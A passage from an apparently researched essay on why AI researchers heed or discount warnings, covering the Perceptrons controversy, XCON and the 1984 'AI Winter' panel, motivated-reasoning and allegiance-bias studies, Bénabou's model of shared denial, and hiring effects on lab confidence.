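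A second layer of units removes the difficulty. One unit can output 1 when at least one input is 1, and another only when both are. A third unit then outputs 1 if the first does and the second does not. Frank Rosenblatt had already described perceptrons with several layers in 1958 and 1962, according to the lecture slides *Neural Networks 1900 1990*. Researchers at the time had no good general way to train them.

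Minsky and Papert's results went well beyond XOR. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recalled that a small one-layer network can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn whether a figure is a single connected object. He and Minsky also proved that learning two tasks in the same network can be arbitrarily many times harder than learning either one separately. Papert said that they had wanted to find out what such networks were good for, and that more than half the book was about things the networks could do.

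Many readers of *Perceptrons* concluded that neural networks of every kind were a dead end. Papert blamed AI's search for universal mechanisms, which encouraged people to judge each type of machine as good or bad in general. The book contributed to this misreading by wrongly suggesting that one-layer networks were central to the approach.

Later accounts have exaggerated the damage. Triple Ampersand (2020) reports a common view that the book led to a decade and a half without AI research, but symbolic AI grew in those years and produced expert systems. Neural network research did shrink, though the book may not have been the only cause. A commenter on the forum post *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that useful networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Papert thought researchers could easily have run the demonstrations of the 1980s in 1970. Both may be right, since the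 1980s network that learned XOR needed only 2,232 training repetitions, far less computing than a practical application would need.

### The official history

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, described the dispute as a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In his view, scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, and a controversy ends when one side has gathered allies and resources that the other cannot match. Over time, other researchers build on the winning view and forget that anyone disputed it, and the losers find it harder to make their arguments sound plausible.

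According to the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could not progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran found that specialists had disagreed about what the results meant much more than this account suggests. He traced the account to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authorities and its own way of allocating resources. Symbolic researchers benefited from the claim that mathematics had eliminated their main rival, because it made their share of the funding look like the result of a fair test. People rewrote the account when neural networks revived.

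Olazaran went further than this evidence requires when he held that a winning side's technical superiority results from the controversy being settled and so cannot explain why it was settled. The XOR proof is valid whichever side wins. Researchers could reasonably disagree only about what it implied for networks with more layers. The symbolic camp had a real argument on that question, since nobody could train such networks well, but it also had a reason to overstate that argument. Olazaran made his research trip to the United States in 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and their supporters had a flattering story of their own to tell.

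Papert himself described part of the motive. He retold the history as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI, wanting to keep the riches of "Lord DARPA", sends him and Minsky to kill her sister Snow White, who stands for neural networks. He then admitted to "some hostility" behind the research. He wrote that part of their drive came from seeing "funding and research energy" go to what he still considered misleading attempts to apply neural networks, but he maintained that most of their motivation was intellectual. The admission is credible because it was unflattering, but nobody can check how much each motive mattered, and Papert may have judged himself generously when looking back over twenty years.

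Minsky and Papert understood perceptrons from years of working on them, but they also had a stake in the outcome because their camp competed with neural network researchers for money. Such a stake is most likely to influence which limits critics study and how far they let others overstate their results.

Papert's later doubts are harder to judge. In 1968 he faulted Dreyfus for ignoring what a far larger computer might do. In 1988 he suggested that the neural network revival might be "built on quicksand", because its results came from toy problems and nobody had shown that they would hold for problems of realistic size. Networks turned out to scale far better than he feared. This looks like a double standard, although he had proved that some of the resources networks need grow very quickly, and he said that brute-force search programs scaled badly too.

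The two disputes fit the accusation that AI researchers judged warnings by their own interests. Many gave too little weight to Dreyfus's warning about rules, which threatened symbolic AI, and too much to *Perceptrons*, which threatened its rival. But *Perceptrons* contained proofs by two experts, while Dreyfus's paper contained mistakes a student could have caught. Two cases are too few to show whether the interests at stake or the quality of the work explains the difference in reception.

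### A dissident inside MIT

Philip Agre had the technical training that Dreyfus lacked. He earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 1988 after working in its AI laboratory, tried to reform the field from within, and later became a social scientist. In a 1997 memoir, he wrote that critics of AI, however scholarly, were sure to be told that they had misunderstood a basic point. Colleagues told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's, and everybody would then believe him.

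Agre thought that this test shut out some criticisms altogether, although it sounds fair. One of his examples was the word "planning". As a technical term, it meant that a machine built a structure much like a computer program and then carried it out, but researchers also used it for almost any orderly behaviour. A critic who denied that people get through the day by planning, in the technical sense, therefore seemed to be denying that their behaviour had any order at all. If the critic built a different kind of program to prove the point, colleagues could describe that as planning too and conclude that it was nothing new.

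Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, built Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising from moment to moment instead of following a stored plan. Agre later decided that Pengi had kept some of the assumptions he wanted to escape. For instance, it had a view of the whole game from above, as if the player had no body and no particular place in the world.

Like Kuhn, Agre attributed much of the resistance to criticism to training. A shared technical language can make a criticism almost unintelligible even to people who have no wish to suppress it. He did not think his colleagues were conspirators or fools. He had shared their habits, and as a student he could read philosophy only as if it were the specification for a machine. He took years to learn to read it any other way. His sponsors also did not enforce conformity in any simple sense. A foundation devoted to military research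 paid for his first five years of graduate study, and it and later ARPA supported him through many months in which he read phenomenology and literary theory alongside his technical work.

Agre's memoir is weak evidence of how often this happened. He was writing about his own struggles after he had left the field, and he warned that his path would sound simpler in the telling than it had been. He did not count the critics who got a hearing. Dissidents could sometimes get a hearing, since other researchers cited the Pengi paper widely, although Agre suspected that the military's growing interest in battlefield robots had helped. Some critics really had missed a basic point, as Dreyfus had with checkers.

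## Private doubt and public confidence in the expert systems boom

During the expert systems boom of the 1980s, many warnings came from people building the systems. At a 1984 conference, leading researchers described how the boom might end in disaster, and much of what they described happened over the next decade. The episode helps show whether insiders fail to hear warnings or hear them and carry on.

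### How an expert system works

XCON, the showpiece of the boom, used if-then rules to process customers' orders for Digital Equipment's VAX computers. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it and called it R1. A typical order had about 90 components, and about one order in five lacked a necessary part. XCON added the missing parts and drew diagrams showing technicians where everything went.

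In *R1*, John McDermott (1980) gives English versions of two rules. One covers a disk drive that connects to two controllers, the units that operate it. In slightly simplified form, if the program is assigning devices, such a drive has no controllers yet, and two controllers of the right type are free, then the program assigns the drive to both and records that each now supports one device.

The program keeps a list of facts about the order. On each cycle it looks for rules whose conditions all match the list, picks one and carries out its action. The action changes the list, so other rules may then apply. For instance, once the program has assigned the drive, those two controllers no longer count as free, and the program moves on to another device. In a test on 50 orders, XCON applied an average of 1,056 rules per order.

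If only one controller is free, the rule's conditions fail and it does nothing. A human would notice the stranded drive, but XCON could deal with it only if somebody had written another rule for that case. XCON moved on from a subtask as soon as none of the subtask's rules applied, without checking whether it was finished. When McCarthy complained that expert systems were "brittle", he meant gaps like this one. Senator adds that the systems could not learn, so people had to enter every change in the world by hand.

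### What XCON saved and what it cost

Most of the work lay in handling exceptions. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott recalls that the prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and handled simple orders correctly. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had about 750 rules, so the true share was about a third. Six experts then checked its work on the 50 test orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at Digital expected it to get at least 90% of orders right before long. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two-fifths of the problems came from bad input or users' confusion. The rest, affecting about a quarter of all orders, came from XCON's rules or its parts database.

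XCON improved, but it also grew. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or around 12 every working day. Digital's Stephen Polit wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers had needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over XCON. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

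XCON probably still saved Digital much more than it cost. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year from XCON alone, less than the $40 million that Digital claimed for XCON and a related system together. Even if each of the 59 staff had cost $200,000 a year, the bill would have been under $12 million. Digital had a reason to advertise its success, though, since it sold computers to AI laboratories and was moving into AI software. XCON was also a poor guide to what other firms could expect, because a company with a smaller problem could face much the same upkeep for far less benefit. Yet for several years, according to Time, it was the only expert system in commercial use by which they could judge the technology.

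McDermott wrote openly in 1981 that the people closest to XCON mostly believed in it and were "willing to shut their eyes when R1 stumbled". Its spokesmen, however, worked hard to keep others from expecting too much, which he thought had helped save the project. He still worried that many supporters did not realise XCON would always make mistakes. He contrasted a finished program, which has no bugs, with human experts: "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." Polit also ended his article with a warning against inflated expectations. Both articles appeared in *AI Magazine*, where any colleague could read them.

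### The 1984 panel

A panel at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, discussed the danger of a collapse. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale, who is not the McDermott who built XCON, chaired the panel.

He began with the "deep unease" he saw among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years, then described a worst case for 1989. Strategic Computing, DARPA's large programme begun in 1983, would collapse because its autonomous vehicles did not work. Japan's Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He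 did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", but he wanted the field to prevent it by disciplining itself and educating the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. Ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him, "Roger, you're promising too much." Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he hadn't, that fifty years might not be enough, and that Charniak was "a wise man". He feared that big companies were filling their AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, he said, their companies' presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and research funding would suffer. He also told the audience, "I got scared and started a company at the same time".

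Ron Ohlander of DARPA was much calmer. At a naval procurement command, he had seen trouble in practically every computer project, but the government had kept buying because there had also been many successes, including key ones. He expected a shakeout among the firms selling AI machines and expert systems, while government funding held steady or grew. Someone in the audience pointed out that DARPA had cut back speech recognition in the 1970s after a five-year programme seemed to have failed. Ohlander put the chances of a repeat at "nil", partly because the head of the agency was enthusiastic, though a later head might not be.

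B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter, but he gave one of the sharpest warnings of the day about the limits of the technology. He said people saw a system that worked and assumed they needed only more of the same, so they talked of running 30,000 rules. He thought the field had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker theories of how to use it.

John McDermott doubted that disappointment would hurt funding at all. He thought customers would simply become better informed when they discovered that expert systems made mistakes or took longer to build than they had hoped. In 1981 he had been less sure, wondering whether any large corporation would be "emotionally prepared" to rely on a fallible program. XCON's success may have reassured him. He also had a stake in the answer, because he had founded an expert systems company, the Carnegie Group.

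The audience was harder to reassure. One person asked for successful systems other than XCON and added, "I don't see any." McDermott named several, but he could not say how much their owners used them or saved with them. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985) counted several hundred in industrial use soon afterwards, but that count does not show how much they saved. Another speaker objected that companies which trained their staff from a book and a tutorial did have high expectations. A mathematician recalled the glut of PhDs in his field in the late 1960s and said that most high-technology fields go through booms and busts. His comment was useful evidence about how often such booms end badly, but nobody on the panel used it to revise the odds. A man from a Fortune 50 company said that his four-person group was already trying to drop the term "AI".

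The journalist Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* raised a different kind of warning. He said public fears about surveillance and lost jobs were well founded, and asked AI researchers to take a position on them, as physicists were expected to do on arms control. Hardly anyone took this up, and the discussion went back to funding, training and the press.

### What happened to the worst case

In 1987 the consultants Butler Cox were still telling customers that expert systems were "now ready for exploitation", although they knew of only a few large successes (Butler Cox, 1987). That same year, the market for specialised AI workstations collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, noted that the expert systems market had been predicted to reach $4 billion but turned out to be about a tenth of that size. Senator estimated that investors had put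 in about $1 billion in 1985 alone.

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as vehicles fail | DARPA dropped its land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money to numerical supercomputing. Speech recognition progressed well. |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere | The project ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals. |
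| Every start-up fails | Many firms failed or reorganised, but four of the leading ones survived until at least 1998. |
| Large companies lose interest | Major companies reduced or ended their commitment, though others kept building systems. |
| Money dries up and researchers rename projects | Research funding fell significantly, and proposals avoided the term "AI". |

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the apocalypse came "just as described". That is slightly too strong, because some firms and projects survived, and AI funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. But the milder version, which Drew McDermott had also thought unlikely, certainly came. His miss shows that he could describe a danger in detail and still give it a low probability, though one miss cannot show that he was badly calibrated. Ohlander was right about the shakeout among companies but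 wrong about his own agency.

Gill gathered data on early expert systems and found that most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992 while about a third continued to thrive, so the collapse also did not prove that the programs had never worked. Technical or economic failure seemed to matter less than other problems: users did not accept the systems, developers left, companies changed their priorities, and teams struggled to move from development to maintenance. Some of these are ordinary management problems, but the technology's limits probably made them worse. Losing a developer does far more harm when a program cannot learn and somebody has to keep rewriting its rules.

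### Pluralistic ignorance and the pull of promises

In pluralistic ignorance, each member of a group privately doubts something but thinks the others do not. For example, every student in a lecture may be lost but stay silent because nobody else has raised a hand. If pluralistic ignorance had kept the boom going, researchers would have underestimated how many colleagues shared their doubts, and an open discussion should have changed a lot.

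The panel fits poorly with the idea that researchers kept their doubts private. Drew McDermott described the unease as a mood he was sure many of his listeners knew. Charniak had warned Schank directly, and the AAAI put the subject on its programme and then in its magazine. Because the organisers had picked speakers to discuss a collapse, the panel cannot show what a typical researcher thought. Newcomers may well have heard mostly confidence. Schank complained that people who used to fight about unsolved problems in public now gave "slick talks" as if they had solved everything. Many customers also missed the discussion. One man in the audience described himself as probably one of the few business people still there.

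The sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology attract the money, staff and allies needed to fulfil them, offers a better explanation. People can make such promises while doubting them. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They said that hype might harm their research by raising hopes they could not meet, yet many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding.

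In the 1980s, Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. The campaign was very successful, and he co-founded three companies. But funding grew faster than the supply of researchers. A DARPA official told Schank that the agency had more research money than it could find scientists to spend it on. Companies paid high salaries for building products, and this drew people away from the unsolved problems that the boom's promises depended on.

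Researchers who saw this had little reason to act alone. A laboratory that made modest claims might lose money and students to a bolder rival, and would hardly have slowed the boom. Even remedies that everyone liked ran into this problem. Several people at the panel wanted universities to train more engineers at master's level, so that companies would stop relying on beginners. Schank agreed that somebody should do it, but said "I don't want to do it," speaking for most of Yale's AI faculty, and that everyone wanted it to be someone else.

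## Motivated reasoning and how it works in groups

Drew McDermott described the collapse of the expert systems boom in detail before it happened, but thought it unlikely. He may simply have misjudged the odds, or he may have believed what he hoped. Psychologists call the second possibility motivated reasoning, in which a person reasons sincerely but what she wants to be true affects which evidence she looks for and how she weighs it. Nobody can now tell whether that happened to McDermott, but experiments can show how a stake in the outcome affects people's judgment in general, and an economist has worked out how the effect might spread through a group.

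### From a wish to a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account. Someone with an "accuracy goal" wants the right answer, while someone with a "directional goal" wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and may combine these into a new theory. They accept the conclusion only if they think they could justify it to a neutral observer. It then feels objective to them because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know and might have been able to justify the opposite.

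For example, an engineer who wants neural networks to keep improving as they get larger might remember three supposed limits that disappeared when networks grew and forget two that remained. Everything she remembers is true, and she could defend her conclusion to a colleague. If she couldn't remember any limits that had disappeared, she would probably have to accept the conclusion she didn't want.

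Kunda and two colleagues tested this kind of memory search by leading some students to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. Students in the first group were quicker to recall times when they had been introverted, and recalled more of them. In a related experiment, both introverts and extraverts shifted their self-descriptions towards the trait they thought was better. The extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, so wanting a trait changed people's beliefs about themselves only within limits.

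Unlike a motivated reasoner, a liar knows that the evidence points the other way. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, threatening to punish lies will do little good, because these professionals do not think they are lying.

Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from ordinary error unless researchers assign people's interests at random, because someone who makes an ordinary error, such as an engineer who relies on a wrong figure in a textbook, is just as sincere. In the 1970s, critics argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be ordinary error. For instance, people who take credit for success may be judging by their past experience.

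Kunda answered them partly with experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. People who had argued for a view they disliked moved towards it afterwards, but only if they had felt free to refuse. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost 4,900 people in 39 laboratories and found that freedom to refuse made no significant difference. The memory experiments do not depend on that result, but it removes one of the main reasons to think a motive was at work in the dissonance studies.

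### Experiments that give people a side

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments in which pairs of students read the same file about a real lawsuit, where an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. One student bargained for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Each also privately guessed what a judge would award, and earned a small bonus for coming within $5,000 of the judge's figure. Students representing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than those representing the driver.

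When the students learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same interests by the time they bargained, so those interests must have affected settlement mainly by changing how the students read the file. In another experiment, asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case cut failures from 35% to 4%. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and found that each side chose comparison districts that favoured its own case.

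Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not settle. Half the auditors read that they worked for the company whose accounts they were checking, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The difference was modest, and a similar one in how the auditors valued items was not statistically significant. But the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

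The auditors earned nothing extra for accuracy, so the next experiment added a payment. It put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. Everyone read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients, then gave the experimenter a valuation that nobody else would see. They were told to be as impartial as they could, and earned $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance ($14 million).

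The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, so paying them for accuracy did not remove the bias. Agents who received a flat fee gained nothing by favouring their clients, but their private valuations were still biased in the client's favour. Agents who shared in their client's gains, or hoped for more business from the client, were not significantly more biased. A third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well the agents knew their clients. This made no significant difference either, although agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased.

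Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a partisan affected agents more than money did. That is reasonable, but each experiment had only 56 agents, about nine in each of six conditions, and could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The bonus was also only $3. Other experiments have found that money matters. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, cites a study by Guy Mayraz in which people who stood to gain from a high price predicted higher prices than people who stood to gain from a low one, even though both groups were paid for accuracy.

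The private valuations rule out lying as the main explanation, because a lie would have cost the agents money, but they don't prove that the agents believed what they wanted to believe. An agent who has just spent half an hour thinking of reasons why a company is valuable will remember those reasons more easily, whether or not she cares about the outcome. The explanation makes little difference to an outsider who has to rely on her valuation.

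Kunda suggests one reason payment may fail. A wish to be accurate helps people only if they know a better way to reason and can use it when they need it. The wish also has to come early. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments reasoned more carefully if they learned this before they saw the evidence, but not if they learned it afterwards. The agents in the E-Settle experiments read the file as partisans and only later had a reason to be neutral.

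### Blindness to one's own bias

People who know about bias still tend to overlook it in themselves. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to students, who rated themselves as less prone to them than the average American. The researchers called this the "bias blind spot". Pronin later traced much of it to people judging others by their behavior but checking themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts. A selective memory search feels like an ordinary one, so an honest person who looks inward will usually find nothing wrong.

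The agents in the second E-Settle experiment, which varied how well they knew their clients, were partly aware of their bias. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.6 million on average, and the sellers' agents thought theirs had raised them by $1.1 million. These estimates imply a gap of about $1.7 million between the two sides, a third of the actual $5.2 million. The agents were also overconfident. When Moore and colleagues offered a larger prize for coming within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57% of agents took the bet but only 25% were close enough to win.

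An AI researcher who says her shares have not affected her judgment may therefore be sincere and still tell outsiders little about whether they have. The same is true of a critic who says he has no ulterior motive.

### Researchers who favour a therapy

Psychotherapy trials offer evidence about researchers with a stake in their own methods. Psychologists use the term "researcher allegiance" for an investigator's belief that one treatment is better than others. It can arise without commercial sponsorship, for example in someone who invented the treatment, trained its therapists or spent a career writing about it. An AI researcher may have a similar attachment to a type of neural network.

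Investigators tend to find that the treatment they favour works better. Early estimates of this effect were very large. According to Winter's *allegiance revisited* (2010), a classic 1999 paper reported that investigators' allegiance to a therapy explained 69% of the variation in results between trials that compared therapies. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. They also found that the result depended on whether the reviewers already favoured the idea of allegiance bias, so the bias apparently affects people who study it too.

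Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. A treatment's advantage, measured as an odds ratio, was 1.31 times as large in trials by researchers with an allegiance to that treatment (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If neutral researchers found that a therapy doubled the odds of recovery, its supporters would on average find that it multiplied them by 2.6. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, however, the neutral researchers reported the better results. The ratio was 2.39 when the researcher had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, but that figure comes from only six meta-analyses. The study found no significant allegiance effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common treatment in the sample.

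Psychologists disagree about the cause. Allegiance may bias researchers, or they may favour a therapy because it is better. They may also deliver their own therapy well and the alternative badly, which would make the comparison unfair even if nobody misread the data. An AI researcher who spent months adjusting her own method and an afternoon on its rival would get the same kind of result.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* by looking only at trauma therapies they considered equally effective. If allegiance merely reflected which therapy was better, it should not have predicted the results of these trials, but it explained 12% of the variation in them. This argument depends on the therapies really being equal. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, a meta-analysis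 of 79 comparisons, found a stronger association where the trials' methods were weaker, which also points towards bias. Dragioti and colleagues found a significant effect of allegiance only in trials where nobody had checked that therapists delivered the treatment as intended, although the difference between the checked and unchecked trials was uncertain.

More recent studies of whether researchers' allegiance to a therapy biases their results have had mixed findings. Zimmerman and Marcus (2024) studied 19 pairs of treatment comparisons in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*. Zimmerman's thesis on the same question, *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, found signs of bias in five of the seven best-matched pairs, while real differences between treatments better explained a minority of results. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) re-examined 50 studies of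 humanistic therapy in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*. Many of the researchers in those studies had included humanistic therapy only as a comparison for a treatment they preferred. Allegiance made a significant difference to only two of five outcomes.

Good study design can probably prevent much of the bias that arises when investigators favour one treatment. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) reports a single trial of three treatments for binge eating, run at several sites by investigators who favoured different treatments. The treatments' relative results did not differ significantly between sites.

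The therapy literature therefore provides evidence of a modest average bias, but it can't show how much of the association is causal, because nobody assigned the researchers their allegiances. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* also distinguishes a possible confounder from a proven cause.

### How denial spreads

Members of a group may also affect how willing their colleagues are to face bad news. In Bénabou's model, denial can spread even though everyone sees the same news and has nothing to learn from the others, because other people's denial changes what the news means for each member. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that people copy each other because they think others know something.

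Suppose five engineers share a project equally, and each must decide whether to continue or stop without seeing what the others choose. Each engineer who continues adds 4 points to everyone's eventual payoff if the project is sound, or subtracts 4 if it is flawed. An engineer who continues also loses 2 points to effort. While they wait for the outcome, the engineers feel hope or dread worth a quarter of the payoff they expect.

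All five now receive news that the project is flawed. An engineer who accepts the news stops. One who explains it away continues, expecting everyone to continue on a sound project and earn 20 points, which gives her 5 points' worth of hope. Her total depends on what the other four do:

| Her choice | The other four accept the news and stop | The other four deny it and continue |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and stop | 0 | −16 damage − 4 dread = −20 |
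| Deny and continue | −2 effort − 4 damage + 5 hope = −1 | −2 effort − 20 damage + 5 hope = −17 |

Denial loses her 6 points whether the others stop or continue, 2 for effort and 4 for the damage she does to her own payoff. If the others stop, denial gains her only 5 points of hope, so she does better to face the facts. If they continue, denial also spares her 4 points of dread about the harm they are doing. That brings the gain to 9 points, so she does better to deny the news too.

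The group can therefore settle into accepting the news, which leaves each engineer with 0, or denying it, which leaves each with −17. In either case, nobody gains by switching alone. Bénabou calls the shared denial "Mutually Assured Delusion". People need not choose denial consciously, since they can avoid thinking about a warning or find reasons to discount it.

When a colleague's mistaken optimism about a disappointing project leads to work that still benefits everyone, the bad news is less frightening and easier to accept, so denial limits itself. Bénabou therefore thinks optimism can help a new business but endanger a large organisation whose mistakes hurt many people. Denial also tends to spread from managers to their subordinates, because managers' decisions affect subordinates more than the reverse. He expects denial to be most common in groups that work on new, complex technologies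 with a small chance of disaster, and whose members cannot easily leave.

The evidence for the model is much weaker than the evidence for individual bias. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and relied mostly on case studies and official inquiries. One study he cites, by Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues, found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. Since they risked their own money, their optimism was probably sincere. But they may have been optimistic about housing before they took the job, and the study does not show that they got their optimism from colleagues.

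### What this implies for AI researchers

AI companies resemble the organisations Bénabou worried about. They work on a new technology with a large possible payoff and, according to many of their own staff, a chance of disaster. An engineer who distrusts her employer can move to a rival, but if she thinks nobody can make large neural networks safe, she will find the same problem there. Leaving would not protect her from what the other companies build, either. For her, a safety warning becomes more frightening the more other people ignore it, which is the condition under which denial spreads in Bénabou's model.

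The harm from ignoring capability warnings is less clear. If one laboratory spends years on a method that turns out to be limited, other researchers may still learn something from it. But if thousands of people raise and spend money on the same promise, their persistence can make the eventual slump worse for everyone, as happened with expert systems.

The 1984 panel fits the model only in part. Leading researchers discussed the danger openly instead of ignoring it, though several thought it unlikely. Bénabou describes something similar in banks before 2008, where analysts knew how badly their securities would do if house prices fell but thought a fall very unlikely. The model also allows a group to stay realistic, so neither open warnings nor silence from AI staff would refute it. A better test would be whether people become more reluctant to accept bad news when their colleagues' mistakes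 can hurt them more.

On Kunda's account, experience could make an expert better at correcting herself or better at defending what she wants to believe. An expert knows more facts that could support a welcome conclusion, but also more that could refute it, and her colleagues are harder to fool. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians and financial planners showed this bias when they judged conflict-of-interest policies for their own professions. Investing experience doesn't seem to remove it either. A study of mutual fund managers by Darwin Choi and Dong Lou, which Bénabou cites, found that they traded more boldly after a good year but no more cautiously after a bad one.

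Experts probably have more room for bias when a question is vague. Kunda cites experiments by David Dunning and colleagues in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on clearly defined ones. Asking them to use a specific definition reduced this tendency. Similarly, an AI researcher has much more room to believe what she likes about whether a model understands arithmetic or is safe enough than about whether it can multiply two ten-digit numbers.

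Outsiders can't use the E-Settle experiments to estimate how large the bias is in an AI laboratory, because nobody can randomly assign a researcher ten years of work on neural networks. Those years could make her far more attached to her side than any student in the experiments was, or she could remember so many failed predictions that she becomes more careful. Most AI researchers chose their side long before they read the latest warning, so they are more like the students who knew whom they represented before they opened the file. The same is true of a critic who has spent ten years on a rival method.

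## Career incentives, and the insiders who warn anyway

A salary, shares and friends at work tie an AI researcher to her side. Her career could affect what outsiders hear from her lab in three ways. Rewards may change what she believes, through motivated reasoning, and penalties may change what she says without changing her beliefs. Even if neither happens, the lab may sound confident because of a selection effect in who chose to join it and who chose to leave.

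These mechanisms are easy to confuse because all of them can make a lab's public statements more confident. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to follow the same people over time. If rewards change beliefs, a new employee should grow more confident after she joins, and faster than her evidence justifies. If penalties suppress speech, she should sound more confident in public than in an anonymous survey. If selection is at work, she should already be more confident than outsiders on her first day.

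### How a lab can grow confident with no change of mind

Suppose 1,000 young researchers are evenly split on whether a lab's methods will be enough to keep its future models safe. The lab hires 100 of the confident ones and 40 of the doubters, perhaps only because fewer doubters apply. Over the next three years, 10 of the confident hires and 20 of the doubters it hired leave.

| Group | Confident | Doubtful | Share confident |
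|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| People the lab hires | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Staff after three years | 90 | 20 | 82% |

In this example, the share of staff who trusted the lab's methods rose from 50% to 82% entirely because of hiring and resignations. Nobody lied, kept quiet or changed their mind. The rise is therefore no evidence about the methods, but a journalist who surveyed the staff and found 82% trusted them might conclude that people who know the lab well have good reason to trust it.

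The confident staff could still be right. But if the 20 doubters left because of something they saw in unreleased models, outsiders should want to know what it was. Selection can also strengthen the other mechanisms. When one in every five or six colleagues is a doubter, instead of one in two, a new employee hears fewer objections to whatever she would like to believe.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

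Academic science provides better data on careers than AI companies do. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

They began with 12,935 leading researchers and found 452 who had died while still active between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these 452 had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm used keywords and the words in titles and abstracts to collect the papers closest to it in content. They treated each of the resulting 3,076 collections as a small subfield.

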